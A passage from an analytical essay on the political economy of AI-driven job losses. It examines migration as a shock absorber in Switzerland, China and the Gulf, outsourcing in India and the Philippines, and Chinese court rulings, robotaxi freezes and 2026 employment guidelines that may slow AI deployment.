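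The Century Foundation, an American think tank, has proposed extending the program to technology. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations, and workers would apply with information about their own layoff. The list would spare them from proving from scratch that technology caused their layoff, but people in exposed occupations who lost their jobs for other reasons could also receive payments. Since March 2025, New York has instead asked employers, on the state's form for announcing mass layoffs, whether AI or other automation was a cause. Employers have little reason to say yes, and those that shrink by hiring fewer people don't have to fill in the form.

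The European fund has a similar gap. Since 2021 it has covered job losses from automation, but normally only when at least 200 people lose their jobs in one restructuring. The British proposal would exclude graduates who have never had a job, because it would require people to have paid contributions first. Denmark's system would cover them, because it lets new graduates draw benefits.

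## Whether migration can carry the adjustment

A state can avoid much of the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs if they move away. Sweden paid people to move to places with more work. But if the people a technology displaces leave the country, or never had the right to stay, vote or claim benefits, they put little pressure on the government that allowed the technology. The cost then falls elsewhere, usually on the place they came from.

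In the invented example, workers lose 60 and block the deployment if more than 30 goes uncompensated. Suppose a share m of the loss falls on people without political influence. Only the remaining 60 × (1 − m) can then lead to a block, and this drops to 30 when m is half. So if half of the displaced workers are foreigners who have to go home, the deployment proceeds without compensation. The host country's own people are 70 better off, compared with 40 if everyone had stayed, because the departing workers bear the other 30 of the loss abroad.

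However, employers often hire migrants because they can pay them less, and a machine saves less when it replaces a low-paid worker. Migrants can therefore reduce the incentive to adopt a technology even as they weaken resistance to it.

### Switzerland exports its unemployment

After the Second World War, Switzerland recruited foreign workers on terms that made it easy to send them home. Under a 1948 agreement with Italy, they could stay for no more than nine months, could not claim social benefits and could not bring their families, according to The Local's *Swiss history* (2020). The government expected young, single people to come, save money and leave again, according to Golder and Straubhaar's *Empirical Findings on the Swiss Migration Experience* (1999). It also expected fewer to arrive in a recession, so that Swiss workers would keep their jobs.

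After the 1973 oil shock, Swiss employment fell by almost 250,000, or 7.6%, between 1974 and 1976. According to Sheldon (2020), in *Unemployment in Switzerland in the wake of the Covid-19 pandemic*, no other OECD country lost as large a share of its jobs after the shock, yet Swiss unemployment stayed below 1%. It would have been close to 8% if everyone who lost a job had stayed in the country and registered as unemployed. Between 1973 and 1977 the number of Swiss people in work fell by 1.1% and the number of foreigners in work by 25.5%. Sheldon estimates that about 80% of the job losses fell on foreigners whose temporary permits obliged them to leave.

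The figures also left out some people who stayed. Until April 1977 about 80% of the labor force had no unemployment insurance, so many people who lost their jobs had no reason to register. Sheldon considers the departures more important than this undercount. Most of those who left went back to countries such as Italy and Spain, which had been hit by the same oil shock.

West Germany's foreign workforce also shrank, but unemployment there passed one million in 1975. Ellermann (2013), in *When Can Liberal States Avoid Unwanted Immigration?*, argues that the two countries differed mainly in permit design. Switzerland enforced rotation from the start, while West Germany routinely renewed permits and let families settle. After 20 years of mass recruitment, workers made up 80% of the foreign population in Switzerland and only 46% in West Germany. In 1978 the German Constitutional Court ruled for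 an Indian construction worker whom the authorities had refused a new permit, finding that years of routine renewals had given him reason to rely on staying.

Switzerland lost the same option more slowly. The share of foreigners with permanent residence rose from 30.8% in 1973 to 51.7% in 1981. In the recession of 1982 to 1984, the number of Swiss people in work fell by 2.9%, while the number of foreigners in work rose by 0.8%. By the early 1990s, when unemployment passed 4.5%, most foreign workers had settled. Afonso (2005), in *When the Export of Social Problems Is No Longer Possible*, reports that many people then blamed the old migration policy for the rise in unemployment. In 1995 unemployment was 8% among foreigners and 3.2% among the Swiss.

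The Swiss permit system does not seem to have made industry modernize faster. *Swiss work and residence permit regulations* argues that the postwar boom led firms to import cheap labor instead of improving their plants. Golder and Straubhaar cite an estimate that productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1962 and 1986, and that foreign labor lowered this growth by about 0.1 percentage points. The effect is small, and part of it arises because foreigners mostly worked in industries that were already less productive. But it suggests that employing workers who are easy to dismiss can slow the adoption of machines as well as make it easier.

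### China's migrants go home

In the second half of 2008, foreign orders for Chinese goods fell sharply. In February 2009, Chen Xiwen, a senior official for rural policy, announced that about 20 million of China's 130 million migrant workers (15.3%) had returned to the countryside without a job. The estimate came from a survey of 150 villages before the Lunar New Year holiday, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Twenty Million Returning Unemployed Migrant Workers to Put Strain on Local Governments* (2009). Many migrants go home for the holiday anyway, so it is hard to know who had left for good. *Weathering a Storm*, a World Bank paper that draws on several sources, estimates that 20 to 36 million jobs were lost, most of them held by migrants.

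These workers were citizens, but the hukou system, which ties many public benefits to a person's registered home, put them in a position similar to that of foreigners in Switzerland. Those with a rural hukou were usually not entitled to the unemployment benefit or minimum income payment of the city where they worked. They also did not count in the official urban unemployment rate, which rose only from 4.0% at the end of 2007 to 4.3% two years later. Workers whom state firms had laid off a decade earlier had access to re-employment centers and received living allowances because they were registered in the cities.

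Villages could take the migrants back partly because most families still had the right to farm a plot of land. The government also announced a 4 trillion yuan stimulus and encouraged employment inland, closer to the migrants' homes. By mid-2009 demand for migrant workers had recovered, and by early 2010 employers were short of labor. A 2009 Hoover Institution analysis attributes most of the unrest in those months to worsening local government and treats the returning migrants as an additional burden.

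The villages had to support people for about a year before the same kinds of jobs came back. If AI had taken the jobs, a stimulus would have restored fewer of them.

The government was also worried about graduates, whom it could not send to a village. According to the CECC, a US government commission on China, Premier Wen Jiabao called jobs for graduates a top priority in December 2008. He expected 6.5 million graduates to enter the workforce in 2009, when the economy would create at most 9 million jobs even if it grew by 8%. Graduates usually expect office work in a city, which is the kind of work language models can do.

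### The cotton picker and the American South

Machines harvested less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. About five million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970. It looks as if mechanization displaced them and they resettled in the cities of the North and West.

*The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) tested whether machines displaced cotton pickers or better-paid work elsewhere drew them away and farmers bought machines to replace them. Wages help distinguish the two explanations, because cheaper machines lower pickers' wages by reducing demand for their labor, while better jobs in town raise them by reducing the supply of pickers. Estimating supply and demand together, Peterson and Kislev attribute 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21% to the falling cost of machine harvesting.

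The timing fits their result, since about 1.5 million Black southerners left in the 1940s, when almost no farmer had a mechanical picker. In *The Second Great Emancipation*, Holley (2000) likewise argues that the picker did not push workers off the land but let cotton growing continue after they had left. Other economic historians think jobs elsewhere pulled people away in the 1940s and machines pushed them out in the 1950s. This is compatible with a 79% average, but it would mean that machines did displace some families in the 1950s.

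If the pull was stronger, migration sped up the adoption of a labor-saving machine by making labor scarce. Opponents of the machine hardly needed to be removed, because southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until 1965. In *Time to Accumulate*, Yang (2024) examines the broader idea that scarce labor can lead a region to develop, and notes that the evidence for it remains limited. Switzerland, by contrast, brought in workers and seems to have modernized more slowly.

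Migration also brought gains, as well as moving the burden of job losses from one place to another. Persky's *Push and Pull in Migration from Southern Farms* describes a consensus among regional economists that the move out of farm work was the main source of growth in southern incomes per head. Those who went north also gained the vote, which gave them more political power than they had before, though not over southern planters.

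In the South, mechanization may have helped social insurance expand, rather than the other way around. Some historians think southern politicians resisted federal welfare programs as long as planters needed workers to be dependent on them, and stopped resisting once the machines arrived.

### Guest workers and AI in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates has the highest share of AI users in the world, 73.3% by Microsoft's count. About nine-tenths of its residents are foreign, and its laws would make it easy to replace many of them. A foreign employee who loses her job has a few months at most to find another or leave. Strikes and independent unions are illegal. Most citizens work for the state, and larger private firms have to employ a rising share of citizens in skilled jobs. A bank in Dubai that replaced its foreign clerks with AI would probably meet no organized resistance. Ellermann also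 notes that illiberal states can rotate foreign workers more easily, and mentions the oil producers of the Middle East.

None of this shows that the rules caused the high rate of use. Microsoft counts people who use AI, and most of those in the Emirates are foreign workers themselves. Showing a connection would require evidence that employers there have replaced more foreign workers with AI than employers elsewhere have replaced citizens, and nobody seems to have published that comparison. TradeArabia's *86% of UAE workers report more job responsibilities despite AI* describes a November 2026 survey by the company TASC in which employees said AI saved them time while their duties grew. That sounds like AI assisting workers, but the survey leaves out anyone who has lost a job and left the country.

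Employment figures for 2026 will not settle the question either, because of the war in the Middle East. *Could a hiring freeze in the Gulf create a talent crisis?* (Lacerda, 2026) discusses employers who had put off recruiting. *'No other option': Gulf expats hunker down between bouts of war* (Gulf Times, 2026) reports that, six months into the war, most foreign workers had stayed.

Qatar is a more informative comparison for the Emirates. Foreigners make up an even larger share of its workforce, and their right to stay also depends on work. Yet Microsoft estimated AI use in Qatar at about 38% in the second half of 2025, close to the British figure and far below the Emirates' 64%. Norway and Ireland were both ahead of Qatar without a comparable system. Microsoft's latest report covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), so economists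 could check whether the share of foreign workers predicts AI use after accounting for income and age.

There are several other plausible explanations for the Emirates' lead:

- The state has promoted AI for years. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Rasheed, in *UAE labour market*, describes its efforts to run government services on AI and data.
- The workforce is young, because most foreigners come in their twenties and thirties and few stay into old age. Many also work in a second language, and chatbots are good at drafting and translating.
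- People trust the technology. In a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman, about two-thirds of people in the Emirates said they trusted AI, compared with about a third of Americans.

The guest-worker system might contribute to both high trust in AI and high adoption. It selects young workers, and polls of residents miss people who had to leave after losing their jobs to AI and who are likely to distrust it. Their departure would also raise the country's adoption rate, just as a company's rate rises when it dismisses people who don't use AI.

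The rules are most likely to matter for driverless taxis. Almost all taxi drivers in the Emirates are foreign, and in November 2025 the Chinese company WeRide and Uber began commercial rides in Abu Dhabi without anyone behind the wheel. They faced no union opposition like the kind that stopped New York's plan. But Waymo was already running driverless taxis in San Francisco, where drivers can vote and organize. Gulf taxi companies also have less to gain from replacing their drivers because they pay them little.

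### When the displaced are citizens

Most of the office workers AI might replace in rich countries are citizens or permanent residents. If one in ten of an insurer's claims handlers is a foreigner who would have to leave, m is 0.1. In that case 54 of the 60 still counts politically, which is well above the threshold. Foreign professionals also tend to settle and bring their families, as Switzerland's guest workers eventually did, and governments that compete for engineers can hardly offer them nine-month permits.

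Citizens can choose to emigrate, but that helps only if other countries have work for them. Nagraj (2026), in *The 15 job roles expected to see the biggest losses by 2032*, reports a World Economic Forum forecast that AI will be the largest cause of job cuts by 2032. A French translator would gain little by moving to Canada if Canadian companies were using the same AI. The shocks of 1973 and 2008 were also international, and the migrants who went home then did so because their country or village had to take them in, even though it had little work.

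### The countries that send workers and services

When a guest worker loses her job, her home country loses the money she used to send and has another person looking for work. India received about 129 billion dollars in remittances in 2024, more than a third of it from the Gulf states. The Philippines received about 38 billion, roughly 8% of its GDP. Replacing many guest workers in the Gulf with AI would therefore hurt countries that had no say in the decision, though many of those workers are builders, drivers and cleaners, whom language models cannot replace.

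Outsourcing lets a company cut foreign jobs without anyone having to move. If an insurer in Ohio replaces its call center in Manila with AI, no American loses a job and none of the dismissed workers can vote in Ohio. Companies are therefore likely to replace outsourced work with AI first.

So far the Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, 3.7% more than the year before, and earned 40 billion dollars, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. The industry has cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an unrealistic goal, since the old target required growth of 9.6% a year. He also points out that we can't tell from the totals how many people the industry would have hired without AI.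 Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, notes that revenue is still rising while job growth slows. One would expect this if each worker were handling more calls. Asian Journal's *AI could lift productivity but pressure routine BPO work, World Bank says* (2026) reports that routine customer service is most at risk.

The evidence on employment in India's software industry is mixed. The five largest companies added 16,055 employees, about 1% of their combined staff, between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). But the staffing firm Xpheno found that headcount at major IT companies had fallen by 3% in 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Both counts could be right if the companies lost IT and engineering staff, the group Xpheno looked at, while hiring in other roles,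 or if most of the losses came before April.

Job advertisements give a clearer picture because they separate exposed work from the rest. The World Bank (2025) found that since ChatGPT's release, South Asian listings for the jobs AI could most easily take over had fallen by about 20% relative to other occupations. In a later presentation, the World Bank (2026) reported that rapid adoption of AI in South Asian outsourcing came with a surge in exports and with job losses among younger workers of upper-middling skill. Losses in the United States are also concentrated among the young, but in South Asian outsourcing many of the customers are abroad. Most South Asians work on farms or in manual jobs and have little exposure to AI. The International Labour Organization expects AI to affect nearly 80 million workers in Southeast Asia but considers large-scale job losses unlikely, according to TradeArabia's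 *AI to impact 80m workers in ASEAN, but large-scale job losses unlikely*.

Politicians in the countries that buy these services may add to the pressure. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill in the US Congress would discourage companies from moving call centers abroad, and the American telecommunications regulator has made proposals with the same aim. Punongbayan warns that clients could postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect, and says researchers should study this separately from automation. If American companies brought the work home and then automated it, few American jobs would replace those lost in the Philippines.

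The countries that lose this work may also receive little of the gain from AI. Clients of Indian IT companies are demanding steep price cuts because of AI, and increasingly pay for results instead of hours worked, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026). Much of the saving then goes to companies in the United States and Europe, where the Indian government can't tax it to support programmers who lose their jobs.

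## Whether China is slowing AI to protect jobs

China has more power than most states to impose job losses on its workers, and it used that power when state firms laid off about 28 million people between 1998 and 2003. That power and its ambitious plan to spread AI favor fast deployment, but China has little to offer people who lose their jobs, and some of its recent measures may slow AI. Its regulators have reportedly frozen robotaxi permits twice, and its courts have sided with workers replaced by AI. In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to be careful with AI in labor-intensive industries. Whether China is slowing AI to protect jobs depends on which of these measures are binding and whether fear of job losses motivated them.

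### What the AI Plus targets count

Under the government's AI Plus plan, the State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It set these targets in August 2025 in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). Smart devices presumably include phones, computers and cars with AI built in, and agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

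Scanlon describes these as targets for AI adoption across key sectors, but they don't refer to a share of firms or jobs, and the State Council doesn't say what the 70% is a share of. If it is a share of users or devices, China could reach 90% without displacing many people, and the target would conflict less with protecting jobs than it seems to.

Official figures on AI adoption are hard to compare. On October 12, 2026, *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that AI adoption across key industries had passed 80%. Eleven days later, Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) put the share of larger manufacturers that had adopted AI by the end of 2025 at just over 30%. Nine months of growth can hardly explain the gap, so the two figures must measure different things, and neither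 measures how many workers AI has replaced.

The signs of restraint also differ in kind:

| Measure | Legal force | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in robotaxi approvals, 2024 | Reported, with no public order | Taxi drivers' jobs |
| Limits on Meituan's delivery vehicles | Informal pressure, according to one person | Couriers' jobs |
| Beijing ruling, published December 2025 | Binds the parties, guides others | Ordinary dismissal law |
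| Hangzhou ruling, April 2026 | Binds the parties, guides others | Ordinary dismissal law |
| Suspension of robotaxi permits, 2026 | Reported, with no public order | Safety |
| State Council guidelines, October 2026 | Instruct officials, encourage firms | Jobs |

### Taxi drivers and couriers

In August 2022 the internet company Baidu began carrying passengers in Wuhan in cars with no one behind the wheel. In mid-2024 the city's taxi drivers petitioned the authorities to restrict the service, Apollo Go, and the dispute spread across Chinese social media. According to Scanlon, the authorities then stopped approving new Baidu vehicles and expansion to new cities for several months. *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, says that regulators wanted to calm the public and that they resumed issuing permits in early 2025.

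Robotaxis are the clearest case of job fears slowing an AI application in China, but safety may also have contributed. In *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says fears about AI and jobs grew after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian in Wuhan.

The drivers also won only a pause on new vehicles and new cities, and the Wuhan service continued. In August 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that an Apollo Go car in Wuhan now covered its direct operating costs, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Baidu had meanwhile cut the price of a vehicle by 60%, to about 205,000 yuan (30,000 dollars).

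The evidence about Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, is much weaker. An industry representative told Scanlon in Beijing in November 2025 that the company had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government was pressing it to protect its millions of couriers. She cites no other source. The claim is plausible, since officials can pressure a company without leaving a public record, but Meituan may also have commercial reasons to go slowly. Courier labor is cheap, and a vehicle can't climb the stairs to a customer's door. A comparison with the driverless fleets of companies that employ few couriers would help separate the two explanations.

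### Replaced workers in court

In 2009 a Beijing technology company hired a man, identified in the published case as Liu, to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 it switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department, then dismissed him late that year. The company relied on a clause in China's Labor Contract Law that allows dismissal when a major change in "objective circumstances" makes a contract impossible to perform. An arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful and two courts agreed, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Beijing's labor bureau published the case on December 26, 2025 as one of its ten typical cases of the year.

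The decision followed April 2024 guidance from Beijing's high court and arbitration commission, under which a change counts only if the employer could not have foreseen it. The examples in Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇*, a Chinese news report on the case, are natural disasters and new laws or policies that force a company to move or stop production. Liu's employer had chosen to adopt AI, so the panel decided that the company could not pass the risk on to him.

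The second case concerned Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for a technology company in Hangzhou. When AI took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the city's intermediate court upheld an earlier ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. The court found that the company had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform, and that the pay cut made the offer of a new position unreasonable. China Daily reports that Zhou won more than 260,000 yuan, apparently in addition to the 311,695 yuan. It also mentions a similar 2024 ruling, in which a Guangzhou court sided with a graphic designer.

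None of this reasoning depends on AI. The mapping company would presumably have lost even if it had replaced Liu with conventional software. What is new is that officials chose to publicize the cases, and the Hangzhou court published its ruling just before International Workers' Day. Chinese judges are supposed to refer to the "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court selects, but "typical cases" from a city's court or labor bureau carry less weight. A judge in another province can decide differently, although many may prefer not to. Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it calls it a significant precedent, as does Scanlon when he compares the Beijing case to binding precedent in the United States.

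The rulings also raise the cost of replacing workers but don't forbid it. Chinese severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, with a cap for high earners, and an unlawful dismissal costs twice as much. A worker with Liu's 15 years of service would get about 15 months' pay for a lawful dismissal and about 30 for an unlawful one. Thirty months' pay is close to Coatanlem and Coste's estimate for the average German layoff, and the insurer in the earlier example would take more than four years to recover it. Unlawfully dismissing a worker with two years of service would cost only four months' pay by the same formula, which the insurer would recover in seven months. Zhou, however, won more than ten months' pay after less than three years.

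Employers can also avoid the problem by agreeing on terms with the worker or, as Taylor Wessing notes, by using a provision that still allows layoffs because of major technological innovation. That provision is meant for larger cuts, and the employer must consult its staff and report its plan to the labor authorities. According to the New York Times report, judges have ruled that AI doesn't justify mass layoffs, but the company that dismissed Liu had not used that provision. It had closed a whole department under a clause for unforeseeable events.

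There is little evidence on enforcement beyond the three publicized cases. A worker has to go through arbitration before a court will hear the dispute, and the employer can then appeal, as Zhou's and Liu's employers both did. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, says people are far more willing to sue now that there is a model case. Meanwhile, employers were adopting AI. *岗位被AI替代,公司把我解雇了!”合法吗?*, a February 2026 Huanqiu report, cites a survey by the recruitment site Zhaopin in which 10.3% of employees said their company used "digital humans". Almost half of these digital humans did jobs like hosting livestreams, answering customers and helping shoppers.

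### The breakdown in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan lost contact with Baidu's servers, and their software stopped them where they were, on ring roads and elevated highways. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped and that other drivers ran into some of them. Emergency buttons did not bring help, and some passengers waited almost two hours for the traffic police to free them. Apollo Go suspended its service in the city the next day.

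In April regulators stopped issuing autonomous vehicle permits nationwide, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Companies could not add cars, start tests or enter new cities, but existing services elsewhere continued. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The three ministries responsible did not answer questions.

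Safety explains this suspension better than job protection does, although Frey counts it as a sign that China is slowing its AI rollout and points out that Wuhan's cab drivers had long wanted restrictions. Regulators asked cities to review their safety procedures and began issuing permits again after the review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). A draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own. A safety review would have been an odd reason to lift a freeze meant to protect taxi drivers. But Bloomberg reports that the government is also weighing public anger over job losses, which may have made officials quicker to act.

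Elected governments suspend robotaxis too. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. That suspension applied only to Cruise, while China stopped issuing new permits to any robotaxi company.

Expansion resumed within months. Shenzhen had changed its law on May 25, during the freeze, to allow driverless taxis throughout the city from July 1 (Trivium China, *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis*, 2026). In October the carmaker Xpeng received permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026). On December 1 the robotaxi company Pony.ai announced that it had received test permits in Changsha (Monika, *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*, 2026).

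Wuhan has recovered more slowly. In August ifeng reported that passengers could order Apollo Go cars again in three districts, but in November local officials said the company was testing in one district to prepare for a gradual return of commercial service. Huxiu reported that several other operators expanded more slowly after the breakdown. Baidu's fully driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170% between the second and third quarters, though the company did not say how many cars it had added.

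### The guidelines of October 2026

The most direct evidence that the Chinese government wants to influence the speed of AI deployment to protect jobs is a set of guidelines on AI and employment from the State Council's General Office, dated October 16, 2026, and published a week later. The full text, which Yicai printed in Chinese, tells officials to promote AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. It also tells them to manage AI's "scope, intensity and pace" carefully in labor-intensive industries, to reduce the harm to workers as far as possible.

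The strongest instruction concerns projects that need official approval to enter a market. If one could cause large job losses, officials reviewing it must assess the risk to employment, and the departments concerned must arrange help for workers who have to change jobs. For other projects, officials should assess the risk where circumstances call for it. Robotaxis probably belong in the first group because they need permits, while software that an insurer installs to process claims probably doesn't.

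The State Council's guidelines place no new duties on firms. They encourage firms to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers before a large AI rollout and help them find other work. The guidelines also set no threshold for a large job loss, no penalty for officials who skip an assessment and no rule that an unfavourable assessment must stop a project. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) adds that it is unclear who will pay for the buffer periods, retraining and income support.

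But Chinese officials often act on such guidance because their careers depend on their superiors' approval. The State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 makes avoiding the risk of mass unemployment its bottom line, and the October guidelines add AI to the existing system for preventing mass unemployment. A mayor whose city had a wave of layoffs would have trouble explaining why he had not assessed the risk.

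The same officials also have to promote AI. The first task in the guidelines is to carry out AI Plus more thoroughly, and another is to make AI cheaper for small firms. A mayor can therefore cite the guidelines to justify either approving or delaying a project. In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state planning institute, suggests a more selective rule that would regulate displacement that brings no corresponding benefit to society. Officials would then have to decide which job losses are worthwhile, and that is much harder than counting them.

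### Who pays when a worker loses a job

China's public social spending is about 10% of GDP, less than half the OECD average, as Frey notes in The Korea Times. The government designed its unemployment insurance for people who lose work in a recession and find similar work afterwards, and only a fairly small share of the unemployed receive it. The payment is a flat sum below the minimum wage. A payment of 2,500 yuan a month would have replaced a tenth of Zhou's salary.

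Many people at risk from AI have little claim to severance or unemployment benefits. More than 200 million Chinese do gig work, such as driving or delivering food, usually without an employment contract, so they cannot sue an employer for severance and often have no unemployment insurance. The October guidelines encourage them to join the pension system and expand a trial of work-injury insurance, but do not offer unemployment benefits. Migrants without a local hukou may not qualify for other city benefits either. In 2008 migrants who lost their jobs could return to their villages, but a driver who has spent 20 years in Wuhan may have no farm to go back to.

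Severance therefore partly fills the role that unemployment insurance has in Denmark. When judges make an employer pay Liu or Zhou, the firm that adopted the technology bears the cost and the state spends nothing. Severance covers workers with contracts but not the couriers and drivers who are most likely to protest in the street.

A government that can break strikes can also tell companies to avoid the layoffs that would cause them. According to Frey, Chinese state media have criticized companies that consider AI layoffs. Telling firms to keep their staff is cheaper for the government than paying benefits, at least until the firms lose money.

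Some prominent people in China want the state to pay more. Liu Qingfeng, founder of the AI company iFlytek and a member of the national legislature, has proposed special insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI. Cai Fang, a leading labor economist, has raised the idea of a universal basic income and subsidies for low-productivity work such as the performing arts. In Cai Fang (2025), *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, he also writes that cutting labor is not the only way to raise productivity, and that law and policy should steer AI companies away from replacing workers. The government has adopted some of this language, but not the insurance or the basic income.

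### Whether AI is spreading more slowly as a result

Scanlon argues that the Communist Party's hold on power depends on rising living standards, and that fear of protest makes officials unusually responsive. She cites experiments in which local governments answered 36% of citizens' queries in China and 22% in the United States. Answering a query is much easier than delaying a technology, so this is weak evidence about AI. She thinks China may be less able to deploy disruptive AI than many people assume, but leaves open whether deployment will slow.

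Frey thinks China is already slowing AI deployment because its safety net is thin. The 2024 pause fits his account, since officials had little to offer Wuhan's drivers except a delay. The other two events he cites are weaker evidence, because the 2026 suspension was mostly about safety and the Hangzhou ruling applied existing law. India's transport minister also rejected driverless cars to protect drivers, which suggests that a weak safety net can have this effect elsewhere. But New York's governor gave way to similar pressure in a richer state with more generous benefits.

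In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, worries that AI could instead spread faster than the state can manage the disruption. AI Plus relies on local governments, which compete with one another. Shenzhen's decision to open its streets to driverless taxis during a national freeze fits this concern. A city that attracts a robotaxi company gets investment and tax revenue, while some of the drivers the company displaces are registered elsewhere and may be another government's responsibility. The central government can tell cities to be careful, but it also judges them on growth.

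A shrinking workforce also gives China reasons to automate. Scanlon reports that the government considers AI essential to growth as the working-age population declines. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. None of the measures since then directly restricts these robots. Retirements make automation easier, but they will slow because China began raising its retirement age in January 2025.

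But the shortage of workers is mainly in factories and care work. Youth unemployment reached a record 18.9% in August 2025 and was still 16.9% the following March, after a surge of new graduates looking for work. Language models affect the office jobs that graduates want, so AI could ease the shortage of workers while adding to the surplus of graduates. The State Council's instruction to deploy AI first where workers are scarce therefore makes sense, and following it would speed up some uses of AI and slow others.

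Even short freezes can matter in a fast-growing industry. If a robotaxi fleet would otherwise double every year, two growth freezes totaling nine months would leave it about 40% smaller than it would have been, until the company catches up. Baidu's service had expanded to 30 cities worldwide by October 2026, but that figure includes cities where Baidu is only testing, so it doesn't show how many cars the freezes kept off the road.

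The new job-risk assessments should provide better evidence. Scanlon and Frey will have a much stronger case if officials reject or shrink projects because of the assessments, and if AI spreads more slowly at firms in labor-intensive industries than at similar firms that are short of workers. If officials approve nearly everything, the guidelines will have served mainly to reassure the public. Overall unemployment can't settle the question because it has not moved much, with the urban rate averaging 5.2% in the first eight months of 2026.

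Like job protection elsewhere, the court rulings and the buffer period do little for graduates whom companies never hire.

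## What differences in absorption change in international competition

Chinese officials who hold back robotaxis to calm taxi drivers may be giving up national power as well as cheap taxis. If a country's power depends on how widely it uses AI, a state that copes badly with job losses could fall behind a rival that copes well. If power depends on having the best models or weapons, the same state could protect its taxi drivers for years without losing much power.

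### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, whether or not they invented it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more valuable. Ding argues against the theory that a country rises by dominating a few fast-growing industries.

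His main cases come from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because mechanization spread across many of its industries, helped by mechanics' institutes that taught engineering at night. In the late 19th century Germany had the best chemists, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in many kinds of factory. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but American firms used computers in more of the economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

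In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of reviews by Drezner, Wei and colleagues with a response from Ding, David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65%.

Ding thinks some countries spread technology faster because they train many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. He is therefore close to the skeptics about absorption capacity, and he considers the United States better placed than China to spread AI. Resistance from displaced workers does not decide any of his cases. Daniel Drezner calls the theory "devoid of politics" because new technology creates losers and Ding writes little about them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier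 technologies because it replaces workers faster. Ding agrees that the politics needs more research. He points out that few people lobby for spreading a technology because each gains only a little, while the losses can fall heavily on one occupation, such as dockworkers, whose members lobby against it.

Klaassen, McDonald and Burrows (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, apply Ding's argument to AI and add the politics it leaves out. They argue that models close to the frontier are good enough for most industries, so the country that uses them most widely will win. They think Western countries need worker protections and independent safety tests to earn the public trust that wide use requires. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But Chinese workers have much weaker protections than most Western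 ones, so the survey is poor evidence that protections create trust. Klaassen and colleagues themselves attribute Chinese trust to decades of technology visibly improving daily life.

They also believe that China may be years ahead in deployment, which Ding disputes. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three surveys of AI use. China is ahead in one, the United States is ahead in another, and they are nearly level in the third.

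### When a lead might last

Some people think frontier AI will reward its developers directly, before it spreads through the economy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and that little time is left to influence the outcome. Anthropic wants stricter enforcement of limits on chip sales to China, which would also hold back some of the company's competitors.

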